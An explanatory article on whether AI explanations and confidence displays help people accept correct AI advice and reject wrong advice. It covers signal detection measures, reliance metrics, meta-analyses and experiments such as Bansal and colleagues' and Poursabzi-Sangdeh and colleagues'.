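# Explanations and uncertainty displays as tools for appropriate reliance on AI

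## What is appropriate reliance, and why were explanations expected to produce it?

Appropriate reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The term applies when a person makes the final decision but gets a suggestion from a machine, as when a dermatologist decides whether to biopsy a mole that software has labelled malignant, or a programmer reads code from a language model. Such systems are right often enough to be worth consulting, but they make enough mistakes that following them blindly does harm. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and it is measured as the share of wrong advice that people accept. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right.

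Designers have tried to help people with this choice by showing more than the answer. Often they add an explanation, which is any information a system gives as a reason for its output, whether or not it reflects how the system produced that output. For the mole, a feature attribution scores how much each part of the photograph contributed to the label, usually as a heatmap over the image. An example-based explanation shows the photograph beside earlier ones with known diagnoses. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output, such as a more regular border. Language models can add a rationale, which is a justification in ordinary language, or a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. They can also cite sources for the reader to open. Some designs present the case for each of two competing answers side by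 side.

Other displays show how uncertain an answer is. A confidence score gives the uncertainty as a number, verbalized uncertainty states it in words ("I'm not sure"), and highlighting marks the passages of a longer answer that are most likely to be wrong.

### Trust, reliance and what makes reliance appropriate

The vocabulary for discussing reliance comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behavior, and it can be absent even when trust is present, since an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on.

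Lee and See opened with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley had named these failures misuse and disuse in 1997. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) equates them with overreliance and underreliance.

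Lee and See distinguish between the calibration and the resolution of trust. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do overall. (For confidence scores, the word has a stricter meaning, which is how closely the stated confidence agrees with how often the answers are right.) Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A pilot whose trust barely changes between conditions where an autopilot performs well and conditions where it performs badly has poor resolution, even if the average level of trust is about right.

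Lee and See gave examples of inappropriate reliance but never defined appropriate reliance, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues pointed out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Later writers have defined it in conflicting ways. Some, following work on robots and automation, consider reliance appropriate when its overall pattern makes the team perform best. By this definition, a person who is right 50 percent of the time should always defer to automation that is right 99 percent of the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition that applies case by case, in which the person should agree with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagree when it is not. By that standard, the person who always defers to the automation still overrelies in one case out of a hundred. Schemmer and colleagues used a third standard in their own experiment, complementary performance,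 which requires the person and the AI system together to do better than either alone.

The case-by-case definition is the one most experimenters need, but it relies on hindsight to judge people's decisions. Some AI errors follow a pattern that an attentive person could learn. Others are random, and because nothing on the screen identifies them, nobody can reliably reject them without also rejecting good advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore defined reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and kept it separate from the person's difficulty in telling cases apart. They compared people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. This comparison shows how much of the loss came from following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much came from failing to tell cases apart.

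Lee and See advised designers to show how the automation works by revealing intermediate results in a form operators can follow. Schemmer and colleagues described how an explanation might help someone respond to a single answer. When the advice is wrong, the explanation may reveal that it violates a basic rule of the task. When the advice is right and the person was mistaken, the explanation may teach them a pattern they did not know. In their example, a child who has only seen big dogs mistakes a very small one for a rat, then sees the AI's label "dog" with the parts of the picture that identify it as a dog marked.

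They also noted the opposite possibility, that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Lee and See had already cited suggestive evidence of this in their review. Pilots became more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

### The standard experiment

Most experiments on this question share one design, and the study by Schemmer and colleagues is typical. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first read each review without help, classified it and rated their own confidence. One group then saw only the AI's classification, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most, identified using LIME, a widely used feature-attribution method. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it. After two practice reviews, they judged 16 reviews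 this way and earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a flat fee.

Researchers ask for an answer before showing the AI's advice because they otherwise cannot tell whether the advice persuaded a person who ends up agreeing with it or only confirmed what that person already thought. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them collected an answer both before and after the advice. A few researchers instead show the advice together with the question, which is closer to how many software products work, and compare the results with those of a separate group that had no AI. A drawback of asking for an answer first is that people may defend the answer they have committed to.

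The classifier in the hotel study was right on about 86 percent of reviews in general, but the experimenters chose the 16 test reviews so that it was right on exactly half. This gave them plenty of wrong advice to study, and it also changes which kinds of behavior look good, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

An explanation can improve how well a person separates correct from incorrect AI answers (discrimination) or shift how readily they accept AI answers in general (the acceptance threshold). Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, can measure the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues,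 2026) followed that approach in reanalyzing ten datasets from medicine, misinformation detection and other fields.

The method starts from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Discrimination is then

d' = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. The threshold is

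c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A negative c means the person leans toward accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean toward rejecting it. The formulas are based on the idea that each piece of advice gives the person some impression of how sound it is. Correct answers tend to give better impressions than wrong ones, but the bell curves for the two kinds of answer overlap. The distance between the curves' centers is d', and c marks the point on the scale of impressions above which the person accepts the advice.

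Suppose that an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong, and that people accept 80 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. They make 640 correct acceptances and 100 correct rejections, for a total of 740 correct judgments. After the designers add an explanation, people accept 90 percent of the right answers and 67 percent of the wrong ones. Correct judgments rise to 786 (720 plus 66), but only because people accept more answers overall. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d', is 0.84 both before and after. If the system were right only half the time, the same shift would lower their correct judgments from 650 to 615.

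| Behavior | H | F | d' | Correct judgments per 1,000, AI right 80% | Correct judgments per 1,000, AI right 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 740 | 650 |
| Explanation that only lowers the threshold | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 786 | 615 |
| Explanation that improves discrimination | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | 780 | 750 |
| Accepting everything unread | 1.00 | 1.00 | not defined | 800 | 500 |

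Accuracy alone can therefore be very misleading. With the better AI, an explanation that makes people more compliant scores higher than one that helps them catch 40 more errors, 786 against 780. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it scores higher than both. Greater compliance raises the score when the AI is right more than about 63 percent of the time and lowers it below that, so a laboratory that tests with advice that is wrong half the time and a hospital that runs a 90 percent accurate system could reach opposite conclusions about the same display.

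Discrimination (d'), the ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, limits how many correct judgments a person can make about when to rely on it. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time and d' is 0.84, even the best threshold for accepting its answers yields only about 807 correct judgments per 1,000, seven more than accepting every answer. If d' rises to 1.37, the best threshold yields about 838.

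The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI work, describes overreliance as a threshold "too lenient for the stakes". In its example, the AI is right four times out of five, but accepting a wrong answer is four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, so a person should lean toward neither accepting nor rejecting (c = 0). The paper counts an error caught as a hit, while Berger and colleagues count good advice taken as a hit. This difference reverses the sign of c but leaves d' unchanged, so comparing thresholds across studies requires checking how each study defines a hit.

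A participant who sees eight wrong answers may well accept all of them or none, and z of 0 or 1 is infinite. The usual fix is to add one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of cases before dividing. The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have the same width. If they don't, a change in threshold alone can look like a small change in discrimination.

Berger and colleagues calculated these rates across their ten datasets, counting only cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice disagreed. On average, people adopted the advice 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Putting those averages into the formulas gives a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people had some ability to tell good advice from bad and a strong tendency to keep their own first answer. On the datasets that included explanations,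 neither d' nor c changed in a consistent direction.

### Other measures of reliance

Many studies report measures other than d', and their results are hard to compare without knowing what each measure counts. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Both measure how often people follow the AI, regardless of whether it was right. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight on advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, which can also be a good or bad response depending on the true value.

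Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that do take correctness into account:

- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was at first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person stood firm.

Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start drop out, because counting them can make the person's own skill look like good judgment of AI advice. Someone who never looks at the AI's advice and answers 75 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly will match 75 percent of the AI's right answers and, if their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, 25 percent of its wrong ones. A researcher who counts every match as an acceptance will calculate a d' of 1.35. Counting only disagreements correctly shows that the advice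 had no influence.

With two possible answers, relative AI reliance is H among the disagreements, and relative self-reliance is 1 − F. In the hotel-review study, relative AI reliance without explanations was 29.6 percent and relative self-reliance was 71.9 percent. Schemmer and colleagues read the second figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But people switched in about 30 percent of cases when the advice was right and 28 percent when it was wrong, a d' of 0.04, which is close to zero. Together, the figures suggest that people mostly kept their own answers, which were correct when the advice was wrong, and could barely tell good advice from bad.

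With highlighted words, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9 percent, while relative self-reliance fell to 69.5 percent, a change well within what chance could produce. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that people had not simply become more willing to follow the AI, since self-reliance would then have fallen too. The averages support this conclusion, with d' rising to about 0.23. But a nonsignificant drop among 199 people is weak evidence that self-reliance did not fall, and testing the two rates separately does not show whether one changed more than the other.

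*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advice drawn from several kinds of data, tested directly whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on following the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387), and the paper warns against reading the gain as better discrimination. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature attributions, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. This is roughly the pattern to expect if explanations lower people's threshold for accepting advice, and a study that reported only relative AI reliance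 would have shown an improvement.

Papers define even familiar terms differently. In the list of formulas that Raees and Papangelis compiled, overreliance is the number of harmful switches divided by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right. By that definition, overreliance falls as the AI becomes more accurate, even if people still accept every wrong answer it gives. Dividing by the number of the AI's wrong answers avoids this problem.

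### From expert systems to experiments on people

The hope that explanations would make machine advice usable is older than machine learning. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections by working through several hundred if-then rules. When it requested information from a physician, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW after a conclusion displayed the rules that had led to it. These answers were faithful, meaning that they reported what had driven the output, because the program used the same rules it displayed.

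A faithful explanation could still be unsatisfying. William Clancey, who turned MYCIN into a teaching program, noticed that the rules often omitted the medical reasons behind them. One rule barred tetracycline for children under eight but did not include the reason, that the drug discolors growing teeth. A physician could therefore see exactly what the program had done and still have no grounds for judging whether it made sense.

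When Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe surveyed physicians about computer advice in 1981, the physicians rated the ability to explain its recommendations as the most important thing such a system could have. They asked what doctors would want before they used a system, and researchers went on to study whether explanations would get the advice accepted. In 1995 Richard Ye and Paul Johnson gave 20 practicing auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system with three kinds of explanation: a trace of the rules, a justification of the reasoning behind them, and an account of the overall strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the conclusions, and justifications worked best. Ye and Johnson set out to measure acceptance, so their experiment gives little evidence of what the auditors would have done with bad advice.

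Schemmer and colleagues describe earlier research on AI advice as mostly an effort to get people to follow more of it, and they give two reasons why this made sense. Researchers often assumed that the advice was perfect. And the people who built an advisor often had something to sell, such as a financial product, and no interest in customers being able to tell good advice from bad. Lee and See had told designers in 2004 to aim "for appropriate trust not greater trust", but it took well over a decade for most experimenters to measure whether trust was appropriate.

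Meanwhile, AI shifted toward neural networks, which have no list of rules to print. Anyone who wants an explanation has to construct one after the fact, for instance by fitting a simpler model to the network's behavior or estimating which inputs mattered. In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a program on explainable AI that was meant to let users understand, appropriately trust and manage such systems. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the program made these after-the-fact methods mainstream and left models that are understandable by design as an afterthought.

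Engineers developed most of the new methods, and the psychologist's question of what an explanation does for its reader came later. In a 2019 survey of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Tim Miller complained that researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what counts as a good explanation. Miller found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. They pick out one or two causes from many, and they explain in conversation, fitting the account to what the listener already knows. A heatmap doesn't compare outcomes, pick out a few causes or adapt to its reader. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had already called for testing explanations on real people doing real tasks, and experiments of the kind described above began to accumulate. By 2021, some of them had shown that explanations could make people more likely to accept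 AI advice whether or not it was right.

After about a decade of such work, two papers from 2026 question the field's aims and its measures of success. Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty researchers from universities and companies, find no agreement on whom explainable AI is for, what it should achieve or how to tell whether it has succeeded. Some projects aim to make users trust the system, others to help developers find bugs, and others to let regulators hold someone responsible. The group also argues that if a simple stand-in model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a black box, so a stand-in must be unfaithful to some degree, or nobody knows how faithful it is. They would prefer to have qualified experts verify the outputs of AI systems and to give up on explaining them to users. Their argument about stand-ins is sound as far as it goes, but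 an incomplete explanation can still reveal an error if it shows the part that went wrong. Only experiments can establish whether that happens often enough to be useful.

The experiments also have limitations. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, ten scored people on the final decision alone, ten used relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and two used a scheme for judging whether the technology's influence did good or harm. Only two of the 22 involved people with expertise in the task or in AI, and seven used simulated systems. More studies reported overreliance (13) than underreliance (eight). Nearly all of these measures also assume that an answer is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. There is not yet an agreed way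 to calculate H and F when a reader keeps three paragraphs of an answer, fixes one and misses an invented reference in another.

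## Do explanations improve decisions on average, and how much could they?

People who see an explanation along with an AI system's answer make slightly better decisions, on average, than people who see only the answer, but the difference is so small that it may not be real. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles in which separate groups of people did the same task with different kinds of help. The tasks included spotting toxic comments, predicting whether a borrower would repay and judging whether a meal was high in fat. Every study measured the share of decisions people got right.

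Haag put these different tasks on one scale using the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. People who received AI answers with explanations outscored people with no help by 0.52 (95 percent interval 0.28 to 0.76), across about 4,600 participants. That difference includes the effect of the AI's answers as well as the explanations. When both groups saw the AI's answer and only one saw an explanation, the difference was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), across about 7,700 participants.

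If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is typical for these experiments, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations amounts to nine more correct decisions in 1,000. A randomly chosen person from the explanation group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if explanations had no effect. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, and the hotel-review experiment had 200 people in total.

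The standardized figure also depends on how many cases each person judges. If everyone is right 70 percent of the time and an explanation adds two percentage points, the effect is about 0.17 when each person judges 16 cases and 0.31 when each judges 50, because chance affects scores less on a longer test. The figure of 0.09 may therefore be small partly because the experiments were short, but that would not be enough to hide a large benefit.

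Nine extra correct decisions per 1,000 would matter in a program that screens a million people, but the gain may not be real. Using a checklist that medical researchers apply to randomized trials, Haag rated 17 of the studies at low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and four at high risk. The main fault was missing information about how experimenters had assigned people to groups. The added benefit of explanations was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which is indistinguishable from zero, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer statistically significant. Four high-risk studies are weak evidence of a pattern, and the comparison with unaided people shows no such trend. Still, the best-run experiments give little reason to think that the average explanation adds anything to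 the AI's answer.

The type of explanation made no significant difference either. The estimated effect was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for feature attributions, 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for examples and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals. Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance, but that is a stronger claim than these intervals support, since the interval for examples includes both a modest harm and a benefit three times the overall average. Haag accounts for the result by arguing that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, so the same type can help in one setting and hinder in another.

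### What the averages hide

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found much the same, from only nine articles. It estimated that AI help with explanations had a benefit of 0.59 over no help and 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) over the AI's answer alone. For the second comparison, the true effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74 (the prediction interval). On this evidence, adding an explanation to a new product could make decisions considerably better or worse.

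Two experiments in that set, both by Alufaisan and colleagues, produced different results with the same kind of explanation. Participants saw the AI's prediction either alone or with a short rule explaining it. The rules lowered their accuracy from 63.9 to 60 percent when they predicted whether defendants would reoffend, while accuracy rose from 70 to 73 percent when they predicted people's incomes, though that rise could be due to chance. Results vary less in Haag's larger pool, where five of the 68 estimates account for most of the variation beyond chance.

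The two meta-analyses also treat confidence scores differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as explanations, while Haag included some studies in which the group without explanations saw confidence scores. If confidence scores help, those studies compared explanations against a stronger baseline.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used a stricter test, comparing people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), although it beat unaided people by 0.64. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's because it compares experiments with explanations to other experiments without them, and differences in task or participants could mask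 a small effect.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, and when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each. People classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. They advise researchers to spend less effort on explanations and more on how to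 divide the work between people and AI.

All three meta-analyses pooled measures of performance, mostly accuracy, and none measured discrimination. The average effect could therefore be near zero even if explanations make people more willing to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, because gains on right answers would cancel losses on wrong ones. Haag's meta-analysis includes only choices between set options, and the only explanations it covers are feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals, so it has no evidence about rationales written by language models. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, which draws on a review of 229 papers, describes the evidence as too fragmented to settle whether explanations work in general. It also finds that experimenters often tested general users on decisions that would normally require an expert.

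### The best anyone could do with the same information

A small average effect could mean that the explanations were poor or that there was little left to gain. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* provides a way to tell which, using an imaginary, ideally rational decision-maker. This decision-maker faces the same cases as the person, sees the person's first answer and the AI's, and chooses between them. It knows how often each is right in every recognizable kind of case, but not which is right in a given case.

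The method needs four quantities, all measured in the payoff that the task offers, such as correct decisions or money:

- The baseline, R₀, is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better overall.
- The benchmark, R, is the payoff of the ideal decision-maker, who chooses case by case.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best payoff the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real people did.
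- The observed payoff, B, is what the real people achieved.

The gap between R and R₀ is the most that combining the person and the AI could add. The framework uses it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases. Payoffs are a better measure than rates of reliance because a different rate doesn't always change the result. If the person and the AI were equally good at every kind of case, following the AI 10 percent or 90 percent of the time would make no difference, and the reliance loss would correctly be zero.

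Suppose a group of dermatologists and an AI system each label 1,000 photographs of moles as benign or malignant. They agree on 600, and 540 of those shared answers are right. Of the 400 disagreements, 250 are over sharp photographs, where the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and 150 are over blurred ones, where it is right only 30 percent of the time. The dermatologists follow the AI in 300 of the disagreements, and they can't tell which of its answers are right among the sharp photographs or among the blurred ones.

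| Decision-maker | Follows AI on sharp photographs (of 250) | Follows AI on blurred photographs (of 150) | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 0 | 0 | 695 |
| Always follows the AI (R₀) | 250 | 150 | 785 |
| Actual dermatologists (B) | 200 | 100 | 775 |
| Ideal, following the AI 300 times (Rᵐ) | 250 | 50 | 825 |
| Ideal, free to choose (R) | 250 | 0 | 845 |

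The dermatologists make 70 fewer correct decisions than the ideal decision-maker. They lose 20 of those by following the AI 300 times when 250 would be best, and 50 by following it on the wrong photographs. Dividing by 60, the gap between R and R₀, gives a reliance loss of 0.33 and a discrimination loss of 0.83. The two add up to more than 1 because the dermatologists do worse than the baseline.

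Telling these dermatologists to trust the AI less would not recover the 20, because the right rate of reliance helps only people who can also pick the right cases. The AI is right in 61 percent of the disagreements overall, so if they cut their acceptances from 300 to 250 evenly across sharp and blurred photographs, they would get about 762 right, down from 775.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applies these measures to three published experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by consulting them, which made complementary performance nearly impossible with any explanation. Heatmaps and a statement of the AI's accuracy led to similar reliance losses, but people who saw the accuracy statement had a smaller discrimination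 loss.

The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the US law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants beat the baseline but captured only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of the loss, and nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

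In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues had asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

These benchmarks are probably too generous. When every case is unique, as law questions are, the data contain no similar cases for calculating how often the AI is right. The main analysis therefore treats the ideal decision-maker as if it knew the answer to each case, so it counts some mistakes as avoidable that nobody could have foreseen. A second analysis grouped similar cases to correct for this, and discrimination loss was still the main problem in the data from Bansal and colleagues.

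### What an explanation can add

An ideal decision-maker who has the photograph and the AI's answer would gain nothing from a heatmap. Software computes the heatmap from the photograph and the model, so it only reworks material that the ideal decision-maker already has and fully understands. In symbols, let x be the input, a the AI's answer and y the truth. If the explanation e is a function of x and a, then

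Pr(y | x, a, e) = Pr(y | x, a).

The explanation doesn't change the chance that the AI is right or which decision is best. Neither does a confidence score that the system computes from the photograph.

This result holds for someone who has already drawn every conclusion the input supports, which no dermatologist with two minutes per patient has done. Suppose the heatmap highlights a ruler at the edge of the photograph instead of the mole. Before seeing the heatmap, the dermatologist could see the ruler but had no reason to think it had affected the model's label.

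People may also know things that are not in the AI's input. For example, a patient may have told the doctor that a dark patch appeared the day after a fall. If a heatmap shows that the label "malignant" depends on that patch, the doctor has reason to discount the label. The doctor needs the heatmap to learn this, although an ideal reasoner who fully understood the model could work it out unaided. Sometimes the AI's input includes material that the person has not read, such as a thousand-page medical record. An explanation that quotes the relevant page then adds information even for an ideal reasoner.

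*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes three measures of an explanation's value. Its theoretical value is the upper limit on how well anyone could do with it. Its human-complementary value is the part of the attainable gain that people's own decisions do not already capture. Its behavioral value is the improvement when people actually receive it. Meta-analyses estimate only behavioral value, so an estimate near zero doesn't show whether the explanation contained nothing people lacked or contained something useful that they missed. A better display or some training might help in the second case, but no redesign of the display will help in the first.

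Some recent work estimates how much useful information people leave unused. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines the value of an extra piece of information as how much it would raise the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who already had the information in people's decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that, in a task where people judged whether videos were fake, the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the information value available in principle, while people's unaided decisions contained about 15 percent. When people could see the AI's predictions, the figure for their decisions rose only to 30 percent. People in that task could have gained far more than they did by making better use of the AI's predictions, even without explanations.

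The AI and people also relied on different cues. The AI's predictions were more closely tied to whether a face flickered, and people's judgments to whether the video showed someone with dark skin. Such differences determine how useful an adviser is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of the AI's signal alone, which benchmark scores reflect, from the value of the AI's and the person's signals together. Two models with the same benchmark score can therefore differ in usefulness as advisers if one fails on cases that people find easy and the other on cases that people also get wrong.

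The ideal decision-maker also knows how often the AI is right in each kind of case. Participants can learn this only if someone tells them or if they see the correct answer after each decision. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used and found that only ten included such feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). When they received both, the combination did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

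This would make sense if people have to learn to tell good explanations from bad ones before they can use them, and it suggests that Vaccaro and colleagues dismissed explanations too early. But only 24 results combine explanations with feedback, against 148 with explanations alone. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the factors in the original meta-analysis.

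## Why do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found signs that explanations help people when the AI is right and hurt them when it is wrong. They had noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made people follow it more often would have looked helpful. For their own experiment, with 1,626 participants, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

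Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative. Others answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions. In pilot tests, people working alone had been right on 85 to 87 percent of the reviews and 67 percent of the questions. Participants who judged reviews earned five cents for each correct decision and at least 50 cents extra if they got more than 90 percent right, a score they could not reach by always copying the AI.

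One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, in one of three forms:

- Explaining one answer meant highlighting the words that counted most toward the AI's choice or, for the law school questions, giving a justification of up to two sentences.
- Explaining two answers meant adding the same kind of support for the AI's second choice, in a different color.
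- Adaptive explanations covered one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was not. On the reviews, the less confident half contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone and 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence score, which beat the AI's own 84 percent. But in none of the three tasks did any form of explanation make people significantly more accurate than the confidence score did. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining one answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would happen if they needed less convincing to accept its answer.

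Overall accuracy can stay the same even when people do much worse on the AI's wrong answers. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point on the right answers offsets a loss of five points on the wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues tested overall accuracy for significance but reported separate results for right and wrong answers only as averages with error bars, so the evidence for a difference between the two is weaker.

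With the book reviews, however, people who saw one answer explained did about 5 percent better than the confidence-only group when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to discount the AI after seeing a few obvious errors. In a sample of written comments, 30 percent of the people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 percent of those who answered law school questions.

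Adaptive explanations made people agree less often with the AI's uncertain answers, as intended, but did not significantly raise people's accuracy. The AI was less confident on 25 reviews, of which it got 18 right and seven wrong. Someone who becomes equally suspicious of all 25 will therefore reject more right answers than wrong ones.

Explanations can also hide an error without making people more compliant in general. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this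 price less than those who didn't, even though the formula showed the cause of the error.

On ordinary apartments, people followed a visible two-feature formula no more closely than a hidden eight-feature one. The problem was therefore closer to a reduced ability to tell good predictions from bad ones than to a greater willingness to accept predictions in general. Misunderstanding the formula doesn't explain the problem either, since the people who saw the two-feature version were the best at predicting its output.

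### Possible mechanisms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula overloaded people with information and drew their attention away from the apartment's odd layout. The effect vanished in their third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model (a form of cognitive forcing). But that experiment also removed a step from the first two, where people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. People who could see the formula guessed the prediction well, so they may have started their own estimate from a figure that was too high.

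The fourth experiment left out the guessing as well, and the effect returned, so a misleading starting point cannot be the whole cause. When the researchers warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, they corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This is consistent with overload, but such a warning would help people who had missed the unusual combination for any reason.

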